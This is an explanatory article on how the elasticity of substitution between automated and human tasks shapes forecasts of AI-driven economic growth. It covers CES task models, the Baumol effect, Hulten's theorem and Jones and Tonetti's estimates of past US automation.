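# The elasticity of substitution between automated and human tasks in AI growth forecasts

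## Tasks, substitution and bottlenecks in growth models

In economic models of automation, the elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how far an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Forecasts of economic growth under artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on it because machines take over some kinds of work long before others. Output grows with the machines if their work can substitute for the work people still do; otherwise, the remaining human work limits output, however good the machines become.

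The models divide production into a large number of tasks. A task is a unit of work that people can do, and that machines can also do once it is automated. The task elasticity, σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two tasks when the tasks' relative price changes by one percent. If drafting contracts becomes one percent cheaper relative to checking them, and law firms respond by using half a percent more drafting per unit of checking, σ is 0.5. Tasks are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

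Some economists set σ well below one and conclude that AI will speed up growth only slowly. Others accept low values but still expect very fast growth once machines do a large share of the tasks. A third group thinks that tasks can easily replace one another.

### A firm with two tasks

Take a law firm that needs drafting and checking, both equally important. It starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. A machine then takes over the drafting and multiplies it by 10, 100 or 1,000, while a person goes on checking at the old pace. Total output depends on σ:

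| σ | Output, drafting × 10 | Output, drafting × 100 | Output, drafting × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 266 |

At σ = 0 the firm needs drafting and checking in fixed proportions. Every contract must be checked, so extra drafts go unused. At σ = 0.5 extra drafting helps a little, perhaps because cleaner drafts need less checking. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase, and output never passes 2. At σ = 1 output is the square root of the amount of drafting, so each tenfold increase in drafting multiplies output by 3.16.

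In the row for σ = 2, checking is no longer essential. With 100 units of drafting and no checking, the firm would still produce 25 units, whereas at σ = 1 or below it would produce nothing.

### The CES function

The numbers in the table come from a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution": a formula that combines inputs with the same σ at every point. Growth models replace the two tasks with a continuum of them:

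$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is total output and $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$. The index $i$ runs from 0 to 1, so the range from 0 to 0.3 covers 30 percent of all tasks, and the integral sums over the tasks. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how important a task is, and many models set it to one for every task. $A$ is overall productivity, which raises output whatever the mix of tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this form of the function, with $Z$ in place of $A$.

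The exponent ρ (rho), the substitution parameter, determines whether plentiful tasks can compensate for scarce ones. When ρ is negative, a large number raised to the power ρ is small, so the term for a plentiful task shrinks towards zero and the scarce tasks account for almost the whole sum. When ρ is positive, the term for a plentiful task grows without limit, so that task alone can keep raising output.

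Some papers report σ and others report ρ. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, converts ρ to σ using σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

| σ | ρ | Relation between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Perfect complements (fixed proportions, or "Leontief") |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | Complements |
| 0.5 | −1 | Complements |
| 0.61 | −0.65 | Complements |
| 1 | 0 | The border case, called Cobb-Douglas |
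| 2 | 0.5 | Substitutes |
| ∞ | 1 | Perfect substitutes |

### Substitutes within a task, complements between tasks

Are machines substitutes for people or complements to them? In a task model they are both, at different levels. Jones and Tonetti write the output of a single task as a plain sum:

$$X_i = \psi_{Ki} K_i + \psi_{Li} L_i$$

$K_i$ and $L_i$ are the capital and labour working on task $i$, and the two ψ (psi) terms are what one unit of each can produce there. Because the output of capital and the output of labour are added together, the two are perfect substitutes within the task, and a firm assigns the whole task to whichever is cheaper per unit of work. If a machine costs 20 cents per document and a clerk costs 5 dollars, the firm uses the machine for every document. A task is automated when the machine becomes cheaper than the worker, either because the machine has improved or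 because wages have risen.

Different tasks, by contrast, may not substitute for each other. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car plant, where welding the chassis does not substitute for installing the brakes, and skipping either leaves no finished car. A robot can therefore replace a welder completely while making the person who fits the brakes more valuable. The example has fixed proportions (σ = 0). A CES function with σ between zero and one is less strict, so a better weld can make up for a little less work on the brakes.

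Economists call a task that limits total output in this way a weak link. Jones and Tonetti, who take the idea from earlier work by Michael Kremer and by Jones, describe an extreme case in which a handful of complementary tasks are combined without weights and all but one have infinite output. Total output then equals the output of the remaining task. In the law firm example, the weights of one half put the limit at twice the output of the human task. A weak link only has to be necessary and slow to improve, and need not be difficult or prestigious work.

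Putting the two levels together gives a formula for the whole economy. Let $f$ be the automated share of tasks, $K$ the stock of capital and $L$ the number of workers, and suppose for simplicity that all tasks are alike. Capital then spreads evenly over the automated tasks, $K/f$ to each, and workers spread over the rest, $L/(1-f)$ to each. Trammell and Korinek, who follow Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put these amounts into the CES function. With $A$ in front, the result is

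$$Y = A\left[f\left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{\rho} + (1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

This holds as long as an automated task gets more capital than a human task gets labour. Otherwise firms would leave some automatable tasks to people.

The term $L/(1-f)$ includes labour reallocation, which the law firm example left out. The person who used to draft can now check. If the automated share of tasks rises from 50 to 75 percent, each remaining human task gets twice as many workers. Automation thus relieves the bottleneck by moving more people to it, while spreading the existing capital over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues conclude that when tasks are complements, automation acts like an improvement in labour combined with capital being spread more thinly, a result they call surprising. When σ is above one, the effects reverse.

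In the formula, workers move between tasks instantly and at no cost. But as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, workers who lose their tasks go through unemployment, and their skills often do not fit the work that remains. This may matter little over a few decades, but over the five or ten years that some AI forecasts cover, it could make the human tasks scarcer than the formula implies.

### The task elasticity and the capital-labour elasticity

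Economists have spent decades estimating the capital-labour elasticity, which measures how easily capital replaces labour in an industry or a whole economy. This is a different quantity from σ, and using it in place of σ is usually a mistake.

Suppose wages rise. Firms respond along two margins. They use somewhat less of the tasks that people do and somewhat more of the tasks that machines do, and σ governs this response. They also hand over to machines some tasks for which the two had cost about the same. The capital-labour elasticity includes both. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, write it as a sum (with the letter λ for what is σ here):

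$$\text{capital-labour elasticity} = \sigma + \frac{1}{s_L}\cdot\frac{\partial \ln \Gamma_K}{\partial \ln w}$$

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour equals σ, the elasticity between tasks, plus a term for the growth in capital's share of tasks as wages rise. That term is the percentage by which capital's task share, $\Gamma_K$, grows when the wage, $w$, rises by one percent, divided by labour's share of income, $s_L$. The task share is weighted by how productive capital is in each task. If σ is 0.5, labour's share of income is 0.6 and a one percent wage rise increases capital's task share by 0.15 percent, the capital-labour elasticity is 0.5 + 0.15/0.6 = 0.75.

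The size of the added term depends on how machines compare with people at the next tasks in line for automation. A small rise in wages shifts many of these tasks to machines if machines are almost as good as people at them, but hardly any if machines are far worse.

Acemoglu and colleagues also give a case, due to Joachim Hubmer and Restrepo, in which tasks are complements but the reassignment of tasks makes the capital-labour elasticity exactly one. An economist who looked only at total capital, labour and output would see a Cobb-Douglas economy with no sign of a bottleneck. Using that elasticity for the tasks in the law firm would replace the row for σ = 0.5 with the row for σ = 1, and a hundredfold increase in drafting would appear to raise output to 10 instead of 1.98.

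Jones and Tonetti conclude that the capital-labour elasticity is an upper bound on σ. Acemoglu and colleagues note that estimating σ itself would require studying situations in which firms cannot reassign tasks, and those are hard to find. The gap between elasticities at different levels of aggregation is an old problem. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Hendrik Houthakker, in which production units with no room for substitution add up to an economy with an elasticity of one.

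### The Baumol effect

The idea that activities with slow productivity growth hold back those with fast growth is much older than the task models. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour grows steadily, and a nonprogressive one, where it hardly grows. His extreme example of nonprogressive work was a horn quintet. A half-hour performance by five players takes two and a half hours of labor, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to speed it up.

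Wages link the two sectors. If productivity and pay in manufacturing both rise by 2 percent a year, the cost of a manufactured good stays the same. Musicians and teachers need roughly the same raises or they will leave, but they produce no more than before, so the cost of a concert or a lesson rises by about 2 percent a year.

What happens next depends on demand, and Baumol worked through two cases. If the share of spending on each sector stays constant, the slow sector's output shrinks towards zero relative to the fast sector's. If buyers instead insist on a constant ratio of the two outputs, workers must keep moving into the slow sector, and growth in total output falls towards zero. In the second case, if each sector starts with half the workers and productivity in the fast sector grows by 2 percent a year, total output at first grows by 1 percent a year. After a century, Baumol's formula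 puts 88 percent of workers in the slow sector and annual growth at about 0.24 percent.

In the CES function, constant spending proportions correspond to σ = 1 and a constant output ratio to σ = 0. The function also covers the cases in between, but it leaves out the effect of rising incomes on demand, which Baumol also allowed for. Trammell and Korinek give the general rule that, with strong complements, growth converges to the rate of the slowest input and that input's share of spending approaches 100 percent.

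When σ is below 1, the Baumol effect reduces the cost share of whatever becomes plentiful. In the law firm with σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in drafting cuts its price relative to checking by a factor of 10,000, so its cost share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. With σ = 1, the share stays at 50 percent. With σ = 2, the relative price falls only tenfold and the share rises to 91 percent.

Jones and Tonetti see this pattern in computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet information technology's share of US private business income rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Complementary tasks would produce such a fall, but this evidence is suggestive at most, because computers are only one kind of capital and their share also depends on how many tasks they have taken over.

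Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is below one, the share of income going to automated tasks depends on two opposing effects. More capital per worker lowers the share by making the output of those tasks cheaper, while each newly automated task raises it. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third, and people continue to earn the other two thirds from an ever-smaller share of tasks. If automation runs too far ahead of investment, however, capital's share can rise to 100 percent.

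### From Zeira's model to AI forecasts

*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) credits David Champernowne with the first model of this type, in 1961. Later work builds on the version in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998), which studies inventions that save labour but require more capital. Firms adopt these inventions only where productivity, and with it the wage, is high enough to make the machine worth buying. Zeira used this to explain why poor countries stay behind.

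In its simplest form, his model combines tasks with σ = 1. More automation then leads to permanently faster growth and a larger share of income for capital. But in the United States, the growth rate and capital's share were both roughly stable over most of the twentieth century, even as machines took over one job after another.

In work that began to appear in 2016, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used a CES function and let research create new tasks for people as well as automate old ones. If the two processes keep pace with each other, the automated share of tasks, the growth rate and capital's share of income all stay constant. In 2017, Aghion and colleagues instead kept the list of tasks fixed and set σ below one, so that the Baumol effect held down capital's share. They also presented AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least two centuries old, and applied the same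 function to both research and ordinary production.

The task model does not require σ to be below one. Nakamura and Zeira need σ above one because firms in their model take up every new task. When tasks are complements (σ below one), an additional task could hold up the rest, so no firm would want it. Jones and Tonetti accept this reasoning but avoid the problem by treating apparently new tasks as new ways of doing old ones. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. It is less clear whether "repair the computer" fits that description, and Jones and Tonetti themselves name it as a task that did not always exist.

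Forecasters had good reasons to adopt the task model. Treating AI as more automation lets them use the historical record to constrain their assumptions, which is the advantage Aghion and colleagues stress. A model with a single block each of capital and labour also has no natural way to represent a technology that can do some tasks but not others. Trammell and Korinek add that wages have stagnated or fallen in heavily automated sectors while average wages rose, which such a model cannot represent. In a task model, AI progress raises $f$, and the same formula can produce anything from a barely visible effect to growth that keeps accelerating. By 2026 Jones and Tonetti could list a series of papers on explosive growth from AI, including work by the researcher Tom Davidson and the research group Epoch AI.

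The formula requires values for σ and $f$, which no statistical agency publishes. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and in which year, a step they describe as "heroic measurement".

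## What partial automation is worth at different elasticities

Suppose machines take over a share $f$ of the tasks and can do any amount of that work at no cost. Even in this best case, output rises only to a ceiling when σ is below one.

### The ceiling on output

Suppose an office has ten workers and ten equally important tasks, with one worker on each, and its output is 1. If machines then take over three of the tasks and σ is below one, those three drop out of the CES sum and the other seven determine output.

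If the three displaced workers leave, each remaining task still has one worker. Output rises by the factor

$$(1-f)^{1/\rho} = \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $f$ = 0.3 and σ = 0.3, this is 1.17. If the three workers move to the remaining tasks instead, ten people share seven tasks, so the office does 10/7 as much of each. The factor becomes

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}\times\frac{1}{1-f} = \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

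which is 1.66. The first formula measures only how far the office can make up for limited human work by using more machine work. At σ = 0 it cannot do so at all, and the whole benefit of automation comes from the workers who move.

| Automated share $f$ | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.6, workers stay | σ = 0.6, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
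| 30% | 1.17 | 1.66 | 1.71 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.69 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 70% | 1.68 | 5.58 | 6.09 | 20.3 |
| 90% | 2.68 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 316 |
| 99% | 7.20 | 720 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

At 90 percent automation, letting workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones raises output tenfold, almost as much as doubling σ from 0.3 to 0.6. Two forecasters can therefore agree on σ and still predict very different gains. Jones and Tonetti, for example, give the gain from automating 95 percent of tasks as 20 to the power σ/(1 − σ), or 3.6 at their σ of 0.3. That formula applies when workers stay in the automated tasks. If they all move, the factor is 72.

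Neither case is realistic, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of AI and growth, presents them as opposite extremes. If half of the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, the factor at 90 percent automation and σ = 0.3 would be about 15. Even this assumes that the workers who move do the new work as well as the people already doing it.

The formulas also work for tasks of unequal importance. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, derive output for an economy with many sectors, both with labour fixed in place and with labour free to move. If productivity in some sectors rises without limit, their results give the two ceilings above, with $f$ replaced by those sectors' initial share of spending. This version is more useful because statistics record spending but not the number of tasks. Jones and Tonetti use it, with inputs fixed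 in place, to estimate what automating all software or all cognitive work would add.

### Why the large gains come late

Output in the table rises slowly at first and then steeply as more tasks are automated. With σ = 0.3 and mobile workers, automating the first half of the tasks multiplies output by 2.7, and going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by another 10. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by 27, as much as automating the first 90 percent. Output grows at each step because the same workforce is concentrated on fewer tasks.

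The gains from automation come late whenever σ is below one, and later still when σ is lower. If workers can move between tasks, machines must take over 60 percent of tasks to raise output tenfold at σ = 0.6, and 80 percent at σ = 0.3. If workers stay in their original tasks, the shares rise to 78 percent at σ = 0.6 and 99.5 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones (2026) also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

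The ceilings assume unlimited machine output, and this assumption matters more at a higher σ. If the automated 90 percent of tasks still need some labour, for instance to run the machines, but only a tenth as much per unit of output as before, and workers can move between tasks, total output rises 6.2-fold at σ = 0.3 and 7.0-fold at σ = 0.6. If the automated tasks need only a thousandth of the labour, the factors are 24 and 103. The economy with σ = 0.3 is then close to its ceiling of 27, while the one with σ = 0.6 has reached only a third of its ceiling of 316. Very large gains at a moderately high σ therefore require an enormous supply of machine work.

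The formulas also assume that labour is the only other input. Epoch AI instead combine the tasks with physical capital and a factor in fixed supply, such as land. If the tasks have an exponent of 0.6 and the other inputs do not grow, a 27-fold increase in the task total raises output only about sevenfold. Part of this limit is temporary, because a richer economy can build more factories and power lines. Land and minerals are harder to expand, but Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise in it.

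### From levels to growth

A ceiling says how high output can go, but forecasts are about how fast it gets there. Let $x$ be the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Taking logarithms of the second ceiling formula and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\text{growth from automation} = \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

If workers don't move, the growth rate is σ$x$/(1 − σ). When workers move, an automation rate of 10 percent adds about 14 percentage points to annual growth at σ = 0.3 and 25 points at σ = 0.6. When they stay, it adds about 4 and 15 points. These are continuous rates, so they differ from the 16 and 30 percent in the first row of the table, which are the gains for a firm that has automated exactly 10 percent of its remaining tasks by the end of the year.

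Many forecasters call growth explosive when it exceeds 30 percent a year. If automation is the only source of growth and displaced workers can move to other tasks, reaching that rate requires automating about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks within a year at σ = 0.3, and 10 percent at σ = 0.6. If they can't move, the figures are 46 and 16 percent.

A constant $x$ produces steady growth, even though the number of newly automated tasks keeps falling. An office with 100 human tasks automates 10 of them in the first year. Some 22 years later, it has about 10 left and automates one that year, with the same percentage effect on output. Growth accelerates only if $x$ rises. If some tasks can never be automated, $x$ eventually falls to zero. Jones and Tonetti show that growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

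### Small improvements and Hulten's theorem

Many economic estimates of AI's effects do not use σ at all. They rest on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an economy that uses its resources efficiently, a small improvement in one activity raises total output by the size of the improvement times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. For a task that uses only labour and capital, sales equal costs, so

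$$\text{percentage gain in output} \approx \text{cost share} \times \text{percentage cost saving}$$

If drafting accounts for a fifth of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, output rises by about 2 percent. The theorem also applies to losses. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10 percent less productive, and total output falls by 2 percent.

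σ drops out because an efficient firm has already divided its workers so that one more hour of drafting is worth as much as one more hour of checking. Moving an hour from one to the other therefore gains almost nothing. When drafting becomes slightly cheaper, the firm benefits from the saving itself, and how it then adjusts the mix of tasks hardly matters. Baqaee and Farhi point out that, for the same reason, whether workers can move makes no difference to a first approximation.

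The approximation fails when the saving is large. The table below applies Baqaee and Farhi's formula for mobile workers to tasks that initially account for 20 percent of costs.

| Cost saving in these tasks | Cost share × saving | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.6 | Gain at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| 90% | 18% | 28% | 38% | 58% |
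| 99% | 20% | 36% | 59% | 151% |
| 100% | 20% | 38% | 75% | unlimited |

For a saving of 10 percent, the choice of σ makes no measurable difference. At 50 percent it changes the gain by a few percentage points, and at 99 percent it changes the gain from about a third to 150 percent.

Multiplying cost share by saving underestimates the gain from large savings, even when σ is low. If tasks that make up a fifth of costs need only half as much labour, a tenth of the workforce becomes free. The other nine tenths can produce the old output, so the whole workforce can produce 11 percent more, rather than 10, even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Economists can also apply the theorem in logarithms, which compounds the gains and gives the column for σ = 1, where cost shares never change and the theorem is exact for improvements of any size. Using the logarithmic version for a large improvement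 therefore amounts to assuming σ = 1.

Baqaee and Farhi's next term shows when the elasticity begins to matter. Write $s$ for the cost share and $a$ for the logarithm of the factor by which productivity rises. With mobile workers,

$$\ln\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} \approx s\,a - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\sigma)\,s(1-s)\,a^2$$

The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second is a correction that grows with the square of the improvement, so it matters only for large improvements. It is largest when the affected tasks account for about half of all costs. If workers cannot move between tasks, 1 − σ becomes (1 − σ)/σ, which makes the correction more than three times as large at σ = 0.3. Workers who can move shift to the tasks that limit output, and Baqaee and Farhi conclude that even a σ near zero need not cause large departures from the theorem if labour can move freely.

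When tasks are complements, the correction reduces gains and magnifies losses. Baqaee and Farhi note that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that a given percentage loss in either one would do the same damage. That is hard to believe for a large power failure. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, they calculate that the theorem alone implies a loss of 0.23 percent of world output, and that the correction raises this to 0.61 percent. They also estimate that the Baumol effect reduced US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by a total of 20 percentage points.

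*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) uses a version of the theorem to forecast the gains from AI, multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving in them. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu's 2024 version put the effect at less than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. They disagree about how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves, not about σ. The method is sound for savings of perhaps a quarter or a third of a task's cost, but it cannot establish what happens if AI does the task for a hundredth of the old price.

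### When automation pays

So far $f$ has been an assumption. In the task models, it follows from the choice that firms make between machine and worker in each task. Jones and Tonetti write this cost test as

$$\frac{\psi_{Ki}}{\psi_{Li}} \ge \frac{r}{w}$$

A firm automates task $i$ when the amount of it that a unit of capital can do, relative to what a worker can do, exceeds the rental price of capital, $r$, relative to the wage, $w$. Suppose a machine writes three reports an hour and costs 12 dollars an hour to run, while a person writes six and earns 30 dollars an hour. The machine is half as productive but costs 40 percent as much, so a report costs 4 dollars instead of 5 and the firm automates. If the wage were 20 dollars, the person would be cheaper.

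The elasticity does not appear in the test, but it affects the wage. When tasks are complements, plentiful machine work makes human work more valuable. If machine work were free and unlimited, all income would go to labour and wages would rise in proportion to output. In that case, with 90 percent of tasks automated, σ = 0.3 and workers able to move between tasks, the wage would be 27 times its original level. If the rental price of machines had not changed, a machine that used to cost 20 times as much as a person for one of the remaining tasks would now be cheaper. Bottlenecks therefore create a strong incentive to automate the tasks that cause them, but only where a machine can do the work.

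Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages could lead to full automation even if machines never improved. In their model, firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace workers completely. Robots become worthwhile when

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $1/\theta$ is the price of a robot that does the work of one person and α is the share of income that goes to equipment. If α is a third, firms start building robots once the average worker's equipment is worth more than half the price of such a robot. An economy that keeps accumulating equipment will eventually pass this point, however expensive the robot. The argument says nothing about whether it takes ten years or two hundred.

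Under the cost test, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. If machines improve gradually, the firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. Jones and Tonetti prove that smooth automation adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines keep improving at the task much faster than workers would have.

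The growth formula, in which automation adds $x/(1-\sigma)$ immediately, seems to contradict this because it includes the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks but omits the loss from spreading capital over more tasks. These two effects cancel at the moment a task gradually switches to machines. The formula is right if machine work is plentiful in each new task from the start. According to Jones and Tonetti, it also holds whenever labour's share of income is constant, because machines are then improving and accumulating fast enough to keep up with automation. They estimate that US private business automated an average of 1.7 percent of its remaining human tasks a year between 1950 and 2023. At σ = 0.3, this implies growth of 2.4 percent a year, close to the actual 2.3 percent growth in labour-augmenting productivity.

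With AI, most of the saving from automating a task may come at once rather than gradually, because a model that could not do the task one year may do it the next for a hundredth of a worker's cost.

### The income share of automated tasks

Under competition, the share of income that goes to capital is also the percentage by which output rises when effective capital grows by one percent. It therefore measures the return on adding more machines. Jones and Tonetti derive it from the CES function as

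$$s_K = \left(\frac{BK}{Y}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

where $BK$ is the capital stock adjusted for its productivity. The exponent is −2.33 at σ = 0.3 and −0.67 at σ = 0.6. If effective capital doubles relative to output while the set of automated tasks stays the same, capital's income share falls to a fifth of its former level in the first case and to 63 percent of it in the second.

If AI systems do a fixed set of tasks and earn 20 percent of all income, doubling their output raises total output by about 8 percent when σ is 0.3 and everyone else works as before. The systems' share of total output falls to 4.7 percent. If total output was initially 100, their owners' income falls from 20 to 5.1, even though the systems do twice as much work. The benefit goes to buyers through lower prices. A supplier with market power would hold back some of the work to protect the price, but the competitive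 model excludes this.

Hulten's theorem explains how such losses add up to a ceiling. Improving a group of tasks by one percent raises output by one percent times the group's current cost share. For the group in the second table, with mobile workers and σ = 0.3, that share is 20 percent at first, 4.8 percent after a tenfold improvement and 1.0 percent after a hundredfold one. A further one percent improvement therefore adds 0.2 percent to output at first, but only 0.01 percent after the hundredfold improvement. At σ = 0.6 the share after a hundredfold improvement is still 3.8 percent, so more computing power for the same tasks remains worth buying for longer.

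Automating more tasks pushes capital's share back up, as Aghion and colleagues showed. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much this has mattered by holding the set of automated tasks in US private business at its 1950 level while machines improve at their historical pace. In this calculation, capital's share of income falls to practically zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 percent. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes the same opposing effects in a model where firms automate by accumulating data. In that model, the effect of automating new tasks dominates in the long run, and capital's share approaches 100 percent even when tasks are complements.

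Because of these opposing effects, income shares are a poor guide to how much work machines already do. With σ = 1 and equal tasks, labour's cost share is one minus the automated share. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that at any other σ, labour's cost share also depends on the wage and the cost of capital. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in US private business in 2023, nearly twice capital's share of income.

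## The view that weak links keep the acceleration slow

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Engines, electricity and computers took over a large part of human work in that time, but growth did not speed up. In slides from May 2026, Jones raises the possibility that such inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while longer.

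Weak links would explain this record, because output depends on the tasks that people still do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists, since software would soon read scans better than they could. Jones points out that there are more radiologists today and that they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. He also cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, a US military research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

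Jones and Tonetti quantify this argument in detail. They estimate how much of past US growth came from automation, then use the same model to simulate the future. They revised the paper several times during 2026, so unless another date is given, their numbers below come from the March 29 version, which sets σ at 0.3.

### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti set out to explain the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that is left after subtracting the contributions of additional capital and labour. In US private business it averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. They split it into two parts:

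$$\text{TFP growth} = \left(\hat Z + \hat\psi_L\right) + s_K\left(\hat\psi_K - \hat\psi_L\right)$$

The hats stand for annual growth rates. The first bracket is a baseline that adds growth in overall productivity, $Z$, which helps every task, to the rate at which people get better at individual tasks. The second bracket is the machine advantage, or how many percentage points faster machines improve than people. It is weighted by capital's share of income, $s_K$, because machines do only some of the tasks.

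No statistic records either part, so both have to be inferred from other figures. Labour-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year, and automation accounts for 2.4 points of that at σ = 0.3, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent, which is 1.3 points above the baseline, so machines must account for those 1.3 points. Machines' share of income averaged 35 percent, and dividing 1.3 by 0.35 gives, after allowing for rounding, a machine advantage of 3.6 points a year.

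| Sector and starting year | Automation rate (% a year) | Machine advantage (points a year) | Machine advantage if the automation rate is halved | Share of TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
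| Software, 1987 | 3.2 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% |
| Computers, 1987 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% |

A baseline near zero means that people have hardly improved at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible. They argue that a college graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950 was. The official data also already exclude the gains from more schooling.

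The machine advantages in the table are lower bounds if the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can often easily do work that people find hard, such as complex mathematics, but have difficulty with walking and seeing, which people find easy. If firms had instead automated tasks that took little labour, automating each one would have freed fewer workers. More of the 2.3 percent would belong to the baseline, and the machine advantage would be smaller.

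The last column of the table comes from the thought experiment in which machines take over no more tasks after 1950 but keep improving at the ones they already do. Capital's share of income then falls to almost zero, so multiplying the machine advantage by that share adds almost nothing to growth. Private business would have lost 1.0 of its 1.2 points of annual TFP growth, or 87 percent when calculated from unrounded figures. The losses are smaller in the individual industries, partly because most of those calculations start only in 1987. In the computer industry, the baseline accounts for 9.0 of the 12.8 points of annual TFP growth.

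Jones and Tonetti's 87 percent figure includes every improvement made to the machines after firms adopt them, so it is consistent with their proof that gradual automation adds nothing to productivity at the moment a firm switches to a machine. They compare the problem to measuring what new companies contribute to growth. Google contributed little in its first year but a great deal since its founding. The thought experiment behind the figure also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the machines at the same pace even if firms could never put them to new uses. Jones and Tonetti concede that research effort would presumably have shifted.

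If the accounting is right, improving machines at tasks they already do soon stops mattering for growth, and growth continued after 1950 because machines kept moving into new tasks. An AI system that becomes a thousand times better at writing code would then add little to growth until AI also takes over the work around the code.

### Counting automated tasks with a language model

These results depend on the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti estimated using ChatGPT. In the January 15, 2026 version of the paper, they called this use of ChatGPT the paper's key "weak link". They had considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but expected trouble keeping the assistants' judgements consistent.

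Instead, ChatGPT's Deep Research tool first listed 100 or more tasks for each industry. Each task had to be essential, something people could do in principle, and part of the industry both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated, at ten-year intervals, how far machines had taken over each task, with fractions such as 35 percent for partial automation. The automated share, $f$, is the unweighted average over all tasks. For private business it rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

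For motor vehicles, Jones and Tonetti instruct the model to consider "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", presumably a phrase left over from the instructions for agriculture. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to obtain margins of error. Repetition will not remove a bias in the task lists, though. The lists include only tasks that existed in 1950, so they omit human work that has appeared since then, such as repairing computers. This probably makes the automated share too high.

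Jones and Tonetti's main finding holds across a wide range of values for σ. When they vary σ from 0.1 to 0.5, the machine advantage in private business ranges from 2.2 to 6.2 points a year, and the share of TFP growth lost in the thought experiment ranges from 57 to 134 percent. A share above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen.

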